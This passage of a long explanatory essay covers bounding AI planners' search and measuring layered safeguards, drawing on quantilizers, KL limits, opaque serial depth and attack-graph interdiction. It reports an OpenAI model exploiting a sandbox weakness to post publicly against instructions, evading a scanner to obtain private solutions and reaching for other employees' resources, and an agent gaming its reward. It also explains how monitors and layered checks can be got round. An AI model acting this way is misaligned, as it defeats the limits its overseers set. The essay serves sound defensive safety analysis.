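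Developers can approximate a quantilizer by generating 10,000 candidates and picking one at random from the best 100. Any circumvention among the 10,000 then has at most a 1 percent chance of being picked. If each candidate has probability p of being a circumvention, the overall risk is at most 100p, compared with a maximum of 10,000p if the planner always took the best candidate. How well this kind of limit works therefore depends on both how many candidates the planner generates and how strongly it selects among them.

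Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility. This is because a developer who knows only the average cost of the base distribution has to allow for the possibility that all of it comes from one action, and the worst case is the action whose probability has increased most. If probabilities can increase by a factor of at most 1/q, it is most useful to increase those of the best actions by that full factor, as a quantilizer does.

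Carey (2019) found in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee requires a limit on how good an action's hidden effects can be. If 1 percent of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and another 1 percent have a hidden harm of 100, the effects cancel out on average and the person seems harmless. But if the harmful actions are also the top 1 percent by the measure the developer chose, a 0.01-quantilizer takes only those actions and causes a harm of 100 each time.

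Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, Video Pinball, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designer did not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed reward in all three games, and quantilizers did better than it did. But a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in Hopper, a simulated walking task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. One reason may be a lack of data, since the top 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games was only about four games.

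Quantilizers also behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row, as MIRI notes. A 0.1-quantilizer can make a bad action ten times as likely at each step, so over ten steps it can make a bad sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps avoids this, because the factor of ten applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for sequences of decisions, but the method works only if costs are independent in a particular sense.

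### When the base is an imitation

Nobody knows how likely people are to take every possible action, so in practice the base distribution would be a model trained on human behaviour. The guarantee would then be relative to that model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that such a model may also generate the actions of very capable or deceptive agents, and that selecting for high utility makes these actions more likely.

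In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that the problem remains even if the model is an ideal imitator of trustworthy people. They studied a common way of training language models, in which the developer rewards the model but penalizes it for diverging from a base model. The usual measure of divergence is the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over the trained model's actions, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to take an action than the base model is. For a q-quantilizer this is exactly ln(1/q). A limit of 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, therefore allows as much divergence as a quantilizer has when q is about one in 22,000.

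Suppose the trusted people would never seize control of their own reward. The imitator has seen only a finite amount of their behaviour, so it has to consider many hypotheses about what they would do next. One is that they will carry on as before. Another is that they will do so until some particular new event happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can tell them apart.

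The imitator gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, it gets about a millionth of the weight. That is small, but larger than the zero probability that the trusted people would give it. When the event occurs, an agent with a KL limit can use part of its allowance to switch to the new behaviour. The imitator then predicts that the new behaviour will continue, so the agent can carry on while using hardly any more of its allowance.

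More training data barely helps. The simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex as data accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write), and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

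With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, which the program rated as neutral and worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the agent sent empty replies less consistently. When a language model compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of cases.

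It seems unlikely that one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student this way, so a small distance from the imitator did not mean a small distance from people. But the experiment doesn't show that a real circumvention would be as simple as silence. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that systems at the time were too weak to show the full failure.

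With the same total allowance, longer conversations produced empty replies about as often as shorter ones in the 10-nat runs and more often in the 20-nat runs. A limit per token can therefore be misleading, because the total over everything the agent does is what matters.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis assigns two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator gives them 0.6 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do. If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than they would. An action they would never take therefore gets zero probability, and no agent with a finite KL limit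 can take it.

This would answer the objection, but nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. The imitator also needs people available to help. An earlier result shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite number, so requests become rare but may never stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies this condition and still leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

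### Caps on reasoning text and running time

A language model that plans in writing uses up tokens. If a developer allows 10,000 tokens and each plan takes 200, the model can write at most 50 plans. A cap on running time works similarly, but how much reasoning fits into an hour depends on the speed of the hardware and how many copies run in parallel.

Neither cap necessarily limits the total search. If the planner can run programs, it can write a few lines of code that check all four million sequences of eleven moves for the camera robot. Writing the code takes very little reasoning text, and running it may take only seconds. A compute budget therefore has to include the computing done by the planner's tools. It also has to include earlier sessions if the planner can save its notes, since the planner can then do much the same work in ten one-hour sessions as in one ten-hour session.

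These caps also affect legitimate work. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine models on mathematics, science, calendar planning, navigation and spatial reasoning, and found that all the tasks could benefit from models writing out their reasoning.

Less reasoning text also gives overseers less to read. A cut-off during use only stops the planner early, but penalizing long reasoning during training could do more harm, because the model may learn to compress its reasoning into text that people can't follow.

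### Reasoning without writing

A model can also reason without writing, so a cap on text leaves some of its reasoning unrestricted. How much depends largely on the model's design. Most language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. Results from the later layers can reach the earlier ones only through the token the model has just written. A long chain of reasoning, where each step needs the result of the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

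*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this into a measure. It represents a model as a circuit of simple operations that each combine at most two numbers. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of these operations between two points that people can read, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same job. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then the two results. Adding a thousand numbers has a depth of only 10.

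Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that performs the same computation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Among the Google Gemma 3 models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, the bound is 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest, which has about 27 times as many parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. A model's unwritten serial reasoning thus increases fairly slowly with its size and the length of the text.

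Other designs could increase depth much faster. In one proposal, the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing tokens. A thousand such steps would raise the bound on depth for the largest Gemma 3 model to nearly 12 million. If a model can store unreadable numbers in a permanent memory and keep working on them, its depth has no fixed limit.

The result also depends on what people count as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once, then revises them repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

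In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter rule for deciding this. Text counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and developers have not added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the text as some other kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before training a model, so it can help them decide whether to train it at all. By this measure, depth has grown slowly across openly available models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

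A drawback of the rule is that ordinary training can make a model's reasoning illegible without changing its measured depth. Models might also learn to hide information in innocent-looking text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks that required written reasoning, but they expect that models trained specifically to hide it would eventually succeed.

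Low serial depth limits how many dependent steps of reasoning a model can carry out without writing them down, but not how many alternatives it can consider in parallel. Complexity theory gives some reason to think that shallow circuits can't solve planning problems in general, but this limit concerns the worst case, and a shallow circuit might still find a particular twelve-step plan. A model that learned the plan in training may only have to recall it.

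Depth therefore needs to be combined with tests of what models can do. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* describes one such test, in which models answer easy mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning. It measures a model's task time horizon, which is how long people would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Redwood had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimate how long a typical contestant in a high-school mathematics competition would take, rather than timing people, so the times are approximate. A model's score is also a lower bound, because better prompting might bring out more ability. A model that can solve only short mathematics problems without written reasoning may still be able to plan further ahead in a computer system it knows well.

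## How short-sighted planners carry out long plans

A limit on search usually applies to one decision at a time, but a planner makes many decisions during a job. A robot that looks only three moves ahead can still make three hundred moves, so it may get around a safeguard in a way it could not have foreseen at the start. The second premise, that the planner stays within its limit, can therefore hold for each decision without holding for the whole job.

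### An hour at the barrier

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). It describes an internal model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that existing safety tests had not revealed.

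In one example, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit their work on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and submitted its entry. OpenAI says that earlier models would stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them.

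OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence and doesn't report how far ahead either kind of model looked. Persistence alone could explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt on a barrier takes a minute and has a 2 percent chance of success. An agent that stops after one attempt has a 2 percent chance of getting through, while one that keeps trying for an hour has about a 70 percent chance, though neither thinks beyond its next attempt. Anyone who judged the sandbox by the earlier models' failures would have partly measured how soon those models gave up.

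### Going far within one session

A planner that can't look far ahead can still carry out a long plan by trial and error, using feedback from each attempt to choose the next. If each of the four dials on a bicycle lock clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries instead of 10,000 and never has to think beyond the next one. Developers can prevent this kind of search by making sure that failed attempts don't reveal how close they came, and that a few failures end the session or bring in a person. But legitimate work also depends on trial and error. A programming agent that had to stop after three error messages would be of little use, so these restrictions have to apply only to attempts to get around safeguards, and developers need a way to recognize those attempts.

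A short-sighted planner can also reach a distant goal by replanning after every step. In this method, which engineers call receding-horizon control, a controller works out the best next few moves, makes the first, and plans again from wherever it ends up. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) cites it as a standard way to make near-term actions serve longer-term objectives.

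Suppose a twelve-step circumvention has three stages of four steps, and each stage yields something useful to the planner, such as files that help with its task. A planner that looks four steps ahead will complete all three stages without ever considering the whole plan. With ten options per step, it evaluates 10,000 sequences at each of twelve decisions, or 120,000 in total, while an exhaustive search of all twelve-step plans would evaluate 10¹². A planner that looks only three steps ahead doesn't see even the first payoff. Whether a planner can complete a circumvention this way depends on the longest stretch without a payoff, which may be much shorter than the whole path. A cap on lookahead therefore prevents such circumventions only if every one includes a stretch, longer than the cap, on which nothing looks better than honest work.

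Even then, the planner's evaluation function may score states within its lookahead partly by what they lead to later, as when the camera robot learned to give a high score to a block in the bottom row. The planner can then carry out a long plan in short stretches, by moving to whichever state within reach scores best. To prevent this, developers have to make the evaluation count only rewards inside the cut-off, or take it from an overseer who gives no credit for steps towards a circumvention, as in MONA. If they fit the evaluation to records of past runs, they also need to keep successful circumventions out of those records.

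### Going far across many sessions

Notes and memory let a planner continue a search that no single session could finish. Suppose getting around a safeguard takes three stages, each with 100 possible approaches of which one works, and a session allows ten attempts. A planner that starts over each session has to solve all three stages within ten attempts, which happens in about one session in 8,000. If it can record what it has tried, it will succeed within 34 sessions, even if it has to repeat the solved stages each time.

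To close this route, developers have to erase or screen everything a planner writes that a later session could read, and they may not control all of it. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public contest entry, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The entry shared a legitimate training method, but knowledge of a weakness in a safeguard could spread the same way.

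Splitting a job among many bounded calls has a similar effect. If one call lists ten subtasks and ten more calls each carry out one of them in up to ten steps, the result can be a hundred-step plan in which no call looked more than ten steps ahead. Another layer of lists can extend the plan to a thousand steps. The calls that carry out the subtasks don't have to be told what the subtasks are for. Drexler's bounded services have the same weakness, because they can be chained to any length. The remedy is to apply the limit to the whole job and to have a person or a monitor examine the assembled plan.

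Finally, a planner may recall a plan from its training data without searching for it. A chess program with a book of openings can play its first fifteen moves with no lookahead. A language model that has read many accounts of how people got around a common safeguard can similarly draw on them without looking ahead. Developers can rule this out only if the training data contain nothing close enough to a working way around the safeguard. They can hardly check that for a large collection of text, but they can make it more likely by using unusual safeguards and keeping the details private.

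### Acceptable steps, unacceptable sequence

In a second case described by OpenAI, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the servers that ran the evaluation. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then changed its approach to get past the scanner, and stated this purpose in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the outcome.

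The approval system in this case checked one action at a time, so it looked less far ahead than the planner it was supposed to restrain. A planner can exploit this through any of the routes above, since they all build a long plan out of short pieces.

After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests, on the principle that a test should resemble real use in length as well as content.
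- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models became worse at this in long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue.
- It gave users better ways to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

These changes are attempts to judge the whole path instead of limiting each decision. None of them shortens the model's horizon or reduces its search.

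OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It gives no numbers, and it notes that the model did not always misbehave in the same way on replay. The severity rating also seems too low for some of the examples. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing resources, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. These actions did little harm because they failed, and similar ones might succeed.

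OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because it covers a short period of restricted use and depends on the company's own monitoring. The report also appeared in the same month as the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt legitimate work less often.

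### Planning inside a next-word predictor

A language model may look ahead even when it has no room for written reasoning and its basic training scores it only on predicting the next word. The numbers it computes at one word remain available when it predicts later ones, so training adjusts the computation at each word to reduce errors on later words as well as the next one.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two ways a model's computation could end up helping with later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that is useless now because it will help later. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps now happens to help later too. To tell the two apart, they trained some models with a method they called myopic training, which stops training from adjusting earlier computation to help with later words.

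On an artificial task that rewarded preparation, ordinary models had errors below 0.1, while myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26, so the myopic models had learned little or nothing. The difference was small on ordinary text. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, had a prediction loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could use only the current word. Breadcrumbs therefore seemed to explain most of what small models did, but pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, with 2.8 billion parameters. Myopic training would remove the incentive for this hidden preparation, though these results suggest that it would reduce performance more in larger models.

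Later work has mostly used rhyming couplets, because a writer who wants a natural second line has to think of the rhyme before reaching it. A study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers inserted a different word there, the model ended its line with that word in 70 percent of 25 poems. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) set out to test the study's findings on other models.

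Results for open models are mixed. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) altered the internal state of 23 models at the end of the first line and found that this changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. One model's original line ended in "sing", but when the model was steered towards a different rhyme, the line ended with "bathed in a golden light". They concluded that such planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters.

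*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model to write a later word and also shapes the words before it to fit. In the Qwen-3 family, only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" because they planned to write "accountant". In couplets, the larger models often chose a rhyme sound in advance but showed little sign of choosing the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

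Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's internal state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. In the largest models of three families, the state at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme, but replacing it substantially redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63 percent of samples. The others, including a model with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. Jacopin made a similar replacement in small models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards this as marking where the Claude finding stops applying, and doesn't claim to refute it.

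Part of the disagreement comes from where in the text researchers alter the model's state. Altering it at the last word of the first line can change the rhyme even if the model has planned nothing, because that word carries its own sound. A change in the words leading up to the rhyme is better evidence of planning, and Maar and colleagues found one. On balance, some models seem to plan a little without writing anything down, and larger models do so more.

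The planning distances in these experiments are short, though. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, while a plan for getting out of a sandbox would have to extend much further. But eight tokens isn't a general limit, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that how far ahead a model's internal state carries information depends on the task. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may put more pressure on it to plan, because its bad planning then affects the results it is trained on. If so, agents trained for long jobs may plan further ahead internally than these experiments indicate.

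### Whether long efforts hold together

A planner could have all six routes open and still get nowhere if it keeps losing track of what it is doing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report evidence that this becomes more common as models work for longer. They divide a model's error on a task into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

and define incoherence as variance divided by total error. If a model answers a question thirty times and always picks the same wrong answer, its incoherence is 0. If its errors scatter so that they average out, its incoherence is 1. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias.

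Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when a model answered the same question repeatedly, the longer half of its answers was more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

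This would make long circumventions less likely than the routes suggest. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going irrecoverably wrong, a 200-step plan succeeds only about 13 percent of the time. Honest 200-step plans would fail just as often, so developers have a strong reason to fix the problem. Averaging several answers already reduces variance in proportion to their number, and larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging rarely works for actions in the world, because an agent often can't undo them. But an agent doesn't need to be consistent to get past a barrier that allows retries, since only one attempt has to succeed, and erratic attempts may cover more possibilities than consistent ones.

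The measure also compares separate runs, so an agent could steadily pursue a way around a safeguard within each run and still count as incoherent because the runs end differently. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious flaws in what they rewarded. Where training rewards the wrong thing, as it does in reward hacking, they expect consistent error to dominate as models become more capable.

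The model in OpenAI's report kept working at one barrier for about an hour, so at least one newer system has shown sustained effort. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions. This fits the idea that models become less coherent over long runs, but it also suggests that longer runs could make circumvention more likely, if a model forgets its restrictions before it forgets its task.

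## Layered safeguards and the length of the shortest way round

Developers can also make circumventions harder to reach without changing the planner's search. The usual approach is defence in depth, which means stacking safeguards so that a planner that gets past one still faces the next. The added safety margin depends on where the extra safeguards go and whether they fail for the same reasons.

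### Barriers as a graph

The system can be drawn as a graph. Each point is a position the planner could reach, such as being inside the sandbox or controlling the off-switch. Each line is a barrier between two positions, labelled with how hard it is to get past. A circumvention is a path from the planner's starting point to a position it should not reach, and a planner that searches well enough will take the easiest one.

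Suppose there are two separate paths, one with three barriers and one with five, and every barrier takes the same number of steps to get past. The table shows what happens as a developer adds barriers to the first path.

| Barriers added | First path | Second path | Shortest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

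The first two barriers lengthen the shortest way round from 3 to 5. The third does not lengthen it further, because the planner can now use the second path instead. If the two paths shared a stretch, a barrier there would lengthen both.

The average keeps rising after the minimum has stopped. More misleadingly, it can also rise when a new path is opened. A third path with ten barriers would raise the original average from 4 to 6, although an extra way in can't make a system safer. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) recounts that network-security researchers have proposed both the shortest path and the average path as measures of security. Others have proposed counting the paths. The count matters most against a planner that generates plans more or less at random.

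### Spending a fixed budget of barriers

A developer with a limited budget has to decide where barriers will lengthen the shortest path most. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, solved this problem for networks in general. The defender moves first and adds length to some of the edges (the lines in the graph). The intruder sees the result and takes the shortest path that remains. The defender therefore wants to find

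maxₓ min_P Σ (cₑ + dₑxₑ),

where the sum runs over the edges e on a path P. Here cₑ is the original length of an edge and dₑ is the length a barrier would add to it. The defender sets xₑ to 1 to place a barrier on that edge and to 0 otherwise, and the barriers together must not cost more than the budget.

Trying every placement quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to put ten barriers on a hundred edges. Israeli and Wood rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, a standard kind of optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, so that ordinary solvers can handle it. They also developed decomposition algorithms that were faster by orders of magnitude.

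Decomposition alternates between the defender's problem and the intruder's. With the two paths above and a budget of three barriers, the algorithm starts with only the three-barrier path on its list, so it puts all three barriers there and calculates a minimum of 6. It then looks for the shortest path in the new graph and finds the other one, at 5. With both paths on the list, no placement of three barriers gives a minimum above 5, and the current placement already achieves that, so the algorithm stops. A budget of two would also give a minimum of 5, and a budget of four would raise it to 6. The algorithm doesn't have to list every path in advance, which avoids a lot of work in a large network.

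Adding barriers one at a time, wherever each helps most, works less well than choosing them together. If two paths around the safeguards have three barriers each, adding a barrier to only one path leaves the minimum number of barriers on any path at three. A developer who judges each barrier separately would therefore conclude that none is worth adding, even though adding one to each path raises the minimum to four.

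The method assumes that the intruder knows where the barriers are and chooses perfectly. This is cautious, because a planner with less information will take a path at least as long. The method also assumes that the defender knows every edge and its length, which is dangerous because a shorter path may be missing from the graph. In software, the missing edges are mostly flaws that nobody has found yet.

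### Counting flaws nobody knows about

Wang and colleagues tried to measure security against exactly these flaws, which security engineers call zero-day vulnerabilities. They start from the assumption that nobody can tell which unknown flaws exist or how serious they are. Instead, they suppose that every service a computer offers over the network has one, and ask how many *different* flaws an intruder would need to reach a given asset. The smallest such number is k:

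k = min over all attack paths of (number of distinct unknown flaws on the path).

Flaws that are already known and unpatched count as zero, because the intruder gets them for free.

Because k counts distinct flaws, it can differ from path length. In one example, an outsider wants to control an inner computer that accepts no direct connections from outside. The attack takes two steps, first to an outer computer and then to the inner one. Both computers run the same remote-login service, so a single flaw in it opens both, and k is 1. If the outer computer accepts logins only from approved addresses, the outsider also needs a flaw in that filter, and k rises to 2.

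To compute k, the method works backwards from the asset. It lists each combination of a flaw and an earlier position that would give the intruder control, then does the same for each earlier position until it reaches the start. This produces alternative sets of flaws, each sufficient for an attack, and k is the number of distinct flaws in the smallest set. The list of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Wang and colleagues prove that finding k is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for every network is unlikely to exist.

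Checking whether k is at least some fixed number is much easier. To show that an intruder needs three or more flaws, the developer only has to try every combination of fewer than three. For a fixed threshold, the time this takes grows polynomially with the size of the graph. The defender can therefore benefit from a depth-limited search too, because it only has to go as deep as the level of safety in question.

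Adding a backup server or varying the software doesn't always raise k. Wang and colleagues consider adding a backup server to a network where an intruder needs two unknown flaws to control the main server. In one position, the backup leaves k at 2, because the same flaw opens both servers. In another, it needs a new connection to the main server, which gives the intruder a shortcut and lowers k to 1. In a third, an intruder who wants to control both servers needs three flaws. If three web servers stand side by side in front of an asset, running different software on each leaves k unchanged, because the intruder has to get through only one of them.

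The computer worm Stuxnet used four different zero-day attacks to spread, so a k of 3 may offer less protection than it seems to. The measure also treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find, so it would rate a path with three trivial flaws as safer than a path with one very obscure flaw. Wang and colleagues suggest weighting flaws by likelihood as a next step, and acknowledge that there was too little data on real attacks and networks to test the measure in the field.

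The starting point matters a great deal for AI agents, because the examples mostly assume an intruder outside the network, while an agent usually begins inside with legitimate permissions. A developer has to count from there, which may well give a smaller k. But if the developer assumes that every computer might already have a hostile insider, k is zero everywhere and can't be used to tell a good design from a bad one.

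### When layers multiply the work

Suppose a door has two four-digit codes. If the lock checks both together and shows only whether the pair is right, a thief may need up to 100 million tries. If it shows whether each code is right separately, the thief needs at most 10,000 tries for each, or 20,000 in total. In general, n layers with N possibilities each take up to Nⁿ tries when checked together, but only up to n × N when checked separately.

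As with the clicking bicycle lock, a planner can tackle layered safeguards one at a time if it can tell when it has got past each one. Most layered systems reveal this, since someone who passes the first login page sees the second. Developers could hide the result of each check until the end, but then honest users wouldn't know which code they had mistyped.

Checking the layers together is not always enough. With double encryption, an attacker can't test either key on its own, but can still search from both ends. For two 56-bit keys, this takes about 2⁵⁷ operations instead of 2¹¹², if the attacker can store about 2⁵⁶ intermediate results.

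Limiting the number of tries changes the picture.

| Two four-digit codes | Most tries needed, with no limit | Chance of success with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Checked together | 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Checked separately, ten tries each | 20,000 | 1 in a million |

With ten tries per code, a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the first code and the same chance of getting past the second. These chances multiply even though the lock checks the codes separately, because a thief who fails at the first never reaches the second. A developer who can't hide a planner's progress can therefore get much of the same benefit by making failed attempts end the session. This works only if knowing one code doesn't help the thief guess the other. If the owner used the same four digits twice, the chance of getting past both is 1 in 1,000 again.

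### Layers that fail together

Most of the case for defence in depth rests on the same multiplication. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, and a single technique with a failure rate of 0.01 would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

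Layers of safeguards are usually only partly independent, and a small shared cause of failure can account for most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three layers each independently miss one attack in a hundred, but that one time in a thousand something disables all three. The independent failures coincide once in a million cases, so the total risk is almost exactly one in a thousand. Adding more layers with the same weakness would barely reduce it. Similarly, if an administrator's password opens four of five layers, a planner that gets the password by passing one barrier has only one more to pass, even though the path appears to have five.

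Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth against misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much a layer adds to AI safeguards.

Earlier research on software gives reason to doubt that layered safeguards would fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. A newer study by Nogueira and colleagues, not yet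 peer-reviewed, found the same pattern in code that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the most direct test for AI agents, using safeguards that approve or block each action an agent proposes. One was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

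| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The rules and the judge come to about 2 layers. The two judges come to about 1.3, so the second adds less than a third of what an independent layer would.

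A safeguard's performance on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule list's misses from 13.9 to 11.1 percent (here counting referrals to a human as misses), but they caught nothing that any set of three judges had let through. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7 percent of dangerous actions, yet caught a few that three judges had all missed. Developers who want a second layer should therefore look for one that works differently from the first, even if it scores worse on its own.

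Judges overlap partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Yang estimates that this explains about 32 to 62 percent of the overlap, depending on the method, and the rest doesn't necessarily come from a shared design. Similarly, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and found the strongest correlation, 0.646, between two detectors that read the same network at different depths, but there was little evidence that their common mechanism was the cause.

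Yang's result for rules and judges is encouraging, but nobody in the tests was trying to get past the safeguards, and the developers had already used many of the test actions to improve the rules. The rules missed 52.9 percent of a set of actions from outside their usual domain. On another set, where every layer missed most cases, the rules' and judges' misses were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

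If 1.3 percent of dangerous actions pass both layers, a planner trying them at random would need about 80 tries on average to find one that passes, compared with 7 or 8 for the rules alone. A planner that is looking for a way through doesn't choose at random, so it may need fewer. The added layer is a real improvement if each blocked attempt has consequences, but if the planner can simply try again, 80 tries may take only a few minutes.

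Some layers also introduce new flaws, as the backup server did. A monitor often needs access to everything it watches, so a planner that takes control of the monitor gains that access too. If a judge reads the text of a proposed action, whoever writes that text can try to influence the judge. Before adding a layer, developers should therefore recompute the shortest path with the layer's connections and permissions included in the graph.

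### The nearest unblocked strategy

Even well-placed barriers don't remove the planner's incentive to get round them. When developers block the best path, the planner takes the next best, which may be almost the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy".

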